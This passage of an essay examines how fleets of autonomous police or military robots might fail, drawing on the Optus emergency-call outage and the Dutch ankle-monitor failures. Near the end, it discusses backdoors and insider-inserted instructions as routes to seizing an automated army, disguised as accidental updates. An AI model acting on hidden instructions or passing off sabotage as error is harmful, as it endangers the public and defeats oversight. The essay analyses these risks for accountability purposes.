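*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could permit the kind of disobedience that people are capable of. It suggests that countries might be safer if each insisted that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, because fully autonomous systems might pursue military objectives without human compassion. An accidental failure would not address that risk, because the robots would follow orders again once engineers repaired them.

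### When nobody answers the emergency line

There is better evidence that a stop failure can harm the public. On September 18, 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus stopped many emergency calls from connecting in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*, by James, reports that 455 of 605 calls to the national emergency number failed over almost 14 hours, and links the outage to two deaths. Chisholm, a senior civil servant, put the number at three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. An ambulance might not have saved these people, but the failure took away their best chance of survival.

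An independent review found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor, Nokia. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still connected by another route through the network, but emergency calls did not, so a customer who tested their phone by ringing a friend would not have noticed the fault.

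In an automated police force, the system that sends robots to emergencies could fail while routine patrols continued. Residents would still see robots on the street, so they would have no reason to arrange another way of getting help.

The Dutch failures also put third parties at risk, because some ankle bands help protect a particular victim from the wearer. If the wearer sabotages such a band, the control room is supposed to inform the police immediately, but during the interruptions the alarm might not have reached it. The minister decided to tell protected victims about the May failure. Officials found no case of a wearer using any of the three failures that year to enter a forbidden area, so the known harm to victims was the loss of protection.

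Robots that stopped in the street, as driverless taxis did in Wuhan, could also delay an ambulance even if the emergency call had gone through.

### When the machines detain or shoot

Scharre gives the clearest argument that a fleet that failed by taking wrong actions would endanger the public, and he lists civilian casualties among the possible results. He is writing about war, and no armed police fleet has failed in this way, so the danger in policing has to be inferred.

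A fleet-wide failure could be worse in policing than in war in some respects. A patrol robot spends nearly all its time among people who have done nothing wrong, so an error could harm far more innocent people than an error in a weapon that hunts radars at sea. Carrying out police orders also takes common sense. An officer told to disperse a gathering might notice that it was a queue for a bus, but a robot could do so only if its software recognised queues.

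Wrongful detention, unlike a shooting, can continue after the fault has ended. In May 2019, when the Dutch justice ministry announced that it had solved the software problem, the people it had taken into custody were still locked up, DutchNews.nl reported. A rollback can restore a robot's software within minutes, but somebody still has to find everyone the robot detained and decide whether to release them. An operator who counted only the time until the repair would understate the harm.

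Officials locked these people up because their ankle bands were no longer being monitored. A failure that stops machines from working can therefore lead officials to detain people, even when the machines themselves detain nobody.

### Release or hold, open or locked

A default state is what a machine does when it has no valid instructions. Designers have to choose it in advance, and their choice largely determines who is harmed when a fleet stops. Some electric locks, for example, open when the power fails so that people can escape a fire. Others stay locked so that a thief cannot get in by cutting a cable.

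| Machine that stops | Default | Whom it protects | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holding a suspect | Release | People detained by mistake | Someone the suspect was attacking |
| Robot holding a suspect | Hold | The suspect's intended victim | A detainee who needs a doctor |
| Street gate | Open | People fleeing a fire or an attack | Residents whom the gate was protecting |
| Street gate | Locked | Residents behind the gate | People trapped on either side |
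| Monitor that loses an ankle band's signal | Assume a fault | Wearers who are obeying the rules | Victims whom a wearer might approach |
| Monitor that loses an ankle band's signal | Assume an escape | Victims | Wearers who are obeying the rules |

In May 2019, Dutch officials jailed about 80 of the 725 wearers and left about 645 free after considering each case individually, according to the minister's first letter to the Tweede Kamer. Under a single default, they would have either jailed all 725 by treating every lost signal as an escape, or left terrorism suspects unmonitored at home by treating every one as a harmless fault. A machine could make similar case-by-case decisions only if it had stored a reliable risk level for each person before the failure.

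The design of the bands reflects officials' choice between these harms. The minister wanted a sturdier band because wearers kept cutting theirs off, but called a completely tamper-proof one an illusion. A band must not injure its wearer further in an accident or prevent doctors from treating a serious wound, so the authorities accept some escapes.

Designers could also set a time limit. A robot that lost contact might hold a suspect for 15 minutes and then let go unless an officer arrived. That would give a victim time to get away and keep a mistaken arrest short. The robot would need its own clock and battery, and preferably a mechanical release in case the faulty update had damaged the timer.

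A repressive government would probably choose differently. If its checkpoints stayed locked and its robots kept their grip when they lost contact, a fleet-wide failure might leave a whole district shut in, even though the robots had stopped enforcing the ruler's orders. That would weaken the idea that such failures free people, because protesters would be unable to reach a square to gather in. The locked gates would also make the failure more dangerous by keeping out ambulances and fire engines.

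### Without trained people to take over

Scharre calls a person who must approve each attack a natural fail-safe. People are also the usual backup when machines stop. In the Netherlands, the prison service had a continuity plan, and police and probation officers knew how to deal in person with people wearing ankle monitors. They also had some practice. Engadget's *Botched update crashes hundreds of Netherlands police ankle monitors* (2019) reports that a mobile network outage in August 2018 had cut off 450 bands and forced a similar rushed response. That outage was a shared-service failure rather than a bad update, but officers needed much the same skills for both.

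The number of officers matters as much as their skill. Suppose a robot fleet stops while it is holding 200 people, and an officer needs 15 minutes to reach and release each one. Two hundred officers could free everyone in 15 minutes, but 20 would need two and a half hours, and longer if they also had to answer emergency calls.

A government could hire more officers after the first failure, but training them would take months. They would also need radios, vehicles and keys that did not depend on the failed fleet, and someone who knew how to command them. In a city that had relied on robots for ten years, few serving officers might ever have calmed a fight or directed a crowd away from danger without a machine's help.

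No city has yet automated its police to this extent, so the loss of a human fallback is a prediction. The Dutch case shows only that people were essential when a much smaller system failed.

A reserve of human officers would reduce the danger to the public, because it could rescue people from faulty robots, and would preserve the chance that somebody would refuse an unlawful order. But the officers could also crush a protest while the robots were down, if they were willing to obey whoever ordered it.

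### Accidents that look like sabotage

A government whose robots stopped during a protest would probably suspect the protesters. Scharre notes that hacking, software errors and unexpected situations can all make weapons turn on the wrong people. A witness might not be able to tell these causes apart. Cloudflare's engineers had good data about their own network and still suspected an attack at first.

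Officials could reasonably suspect protesters of sabotage and still be wrong. Suppose officials believe there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will sabotage the fleet on the day of a large protest, and that accidents stop the fleet on two random days a year. The chance of an accident that day is then about 0.5 percent. If the fleet stops, the probability that sabotage caused it is about 65 percent, so an official who always blamed the protesters would be wrong about one time in three. On a quiet day, when the chance of sabotage might be only 0.01 percent, the same failure would almost certainly be an accident.

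The harm done by mistaking a fault for an attack depends on what officials can do in response. At Cloudflare, the mistake may have delayed a repair. In Iowa, technicians who mistook McAfee's faulty update for a worm shut down a network that included an emergency call centre. A government that blamed a crowd for its fleet's failure might send soldiers or a second fleet to attack the crowd. Scharre mentions unintended escalation in a crisis as one danger of a failed weapon. He has rival armies in mind, but the same could happen between a government and its citizens. The computer cases are good evidence that people mistake faults for attacks, but they don't show how often a government would respond with violence.

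### Deliberate acts that pass for accidents

A government could also order its robots to fire on a crowd and then blame an update. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways to take over an automated army. A well-made backdoor or instruction might look exactly like a programmer's mistake, and the excuse would be easy to believe if the force had already had several real accidents.

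No government is known to have done this with a robot force. The closest evidence is explanations that outsiders could not fully check, such as xAI's statement that an accident caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

Outsiders might know even less about a police fleet. Veitch quotes Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser, who says that trade secret laws often prevent public review of companies that supply surveillance and security systems to governments. Those governments are often reluctant to reveal how the systems perform. Veitch goes further and argues that legal categories such as intention are ceasing to apply to autonomous AI at all. That seems too strong for a faulty update, since particular people wrote, tested and approved it. A court could question them if it could get the records.

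Investigators trying to find out whether a faulty update was deliberate would learn more from who asked for the change, which tests the maker skipped, and when headquarters first heard that something was wrong than from a valid digital signature, which would not show intent. If reports of shootings arrived at noon and nobody halted the robots until six, the update could have been an accident, but officials would still have to explain the six-hour delay.

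Someone outside the force would have to hold copies of these records, which a repressive government is unlikely to allow. Even where oversight exists, the operator usually gives the first account, and it can be badly wrong. Optus told the Australian government about its fault at 2:45 p.m., more than 14 hours after the upgrade began. Seven minutes later it reported that it had fixed the fault and that up to ten calls had failed. The review later counted 455 failed calls.
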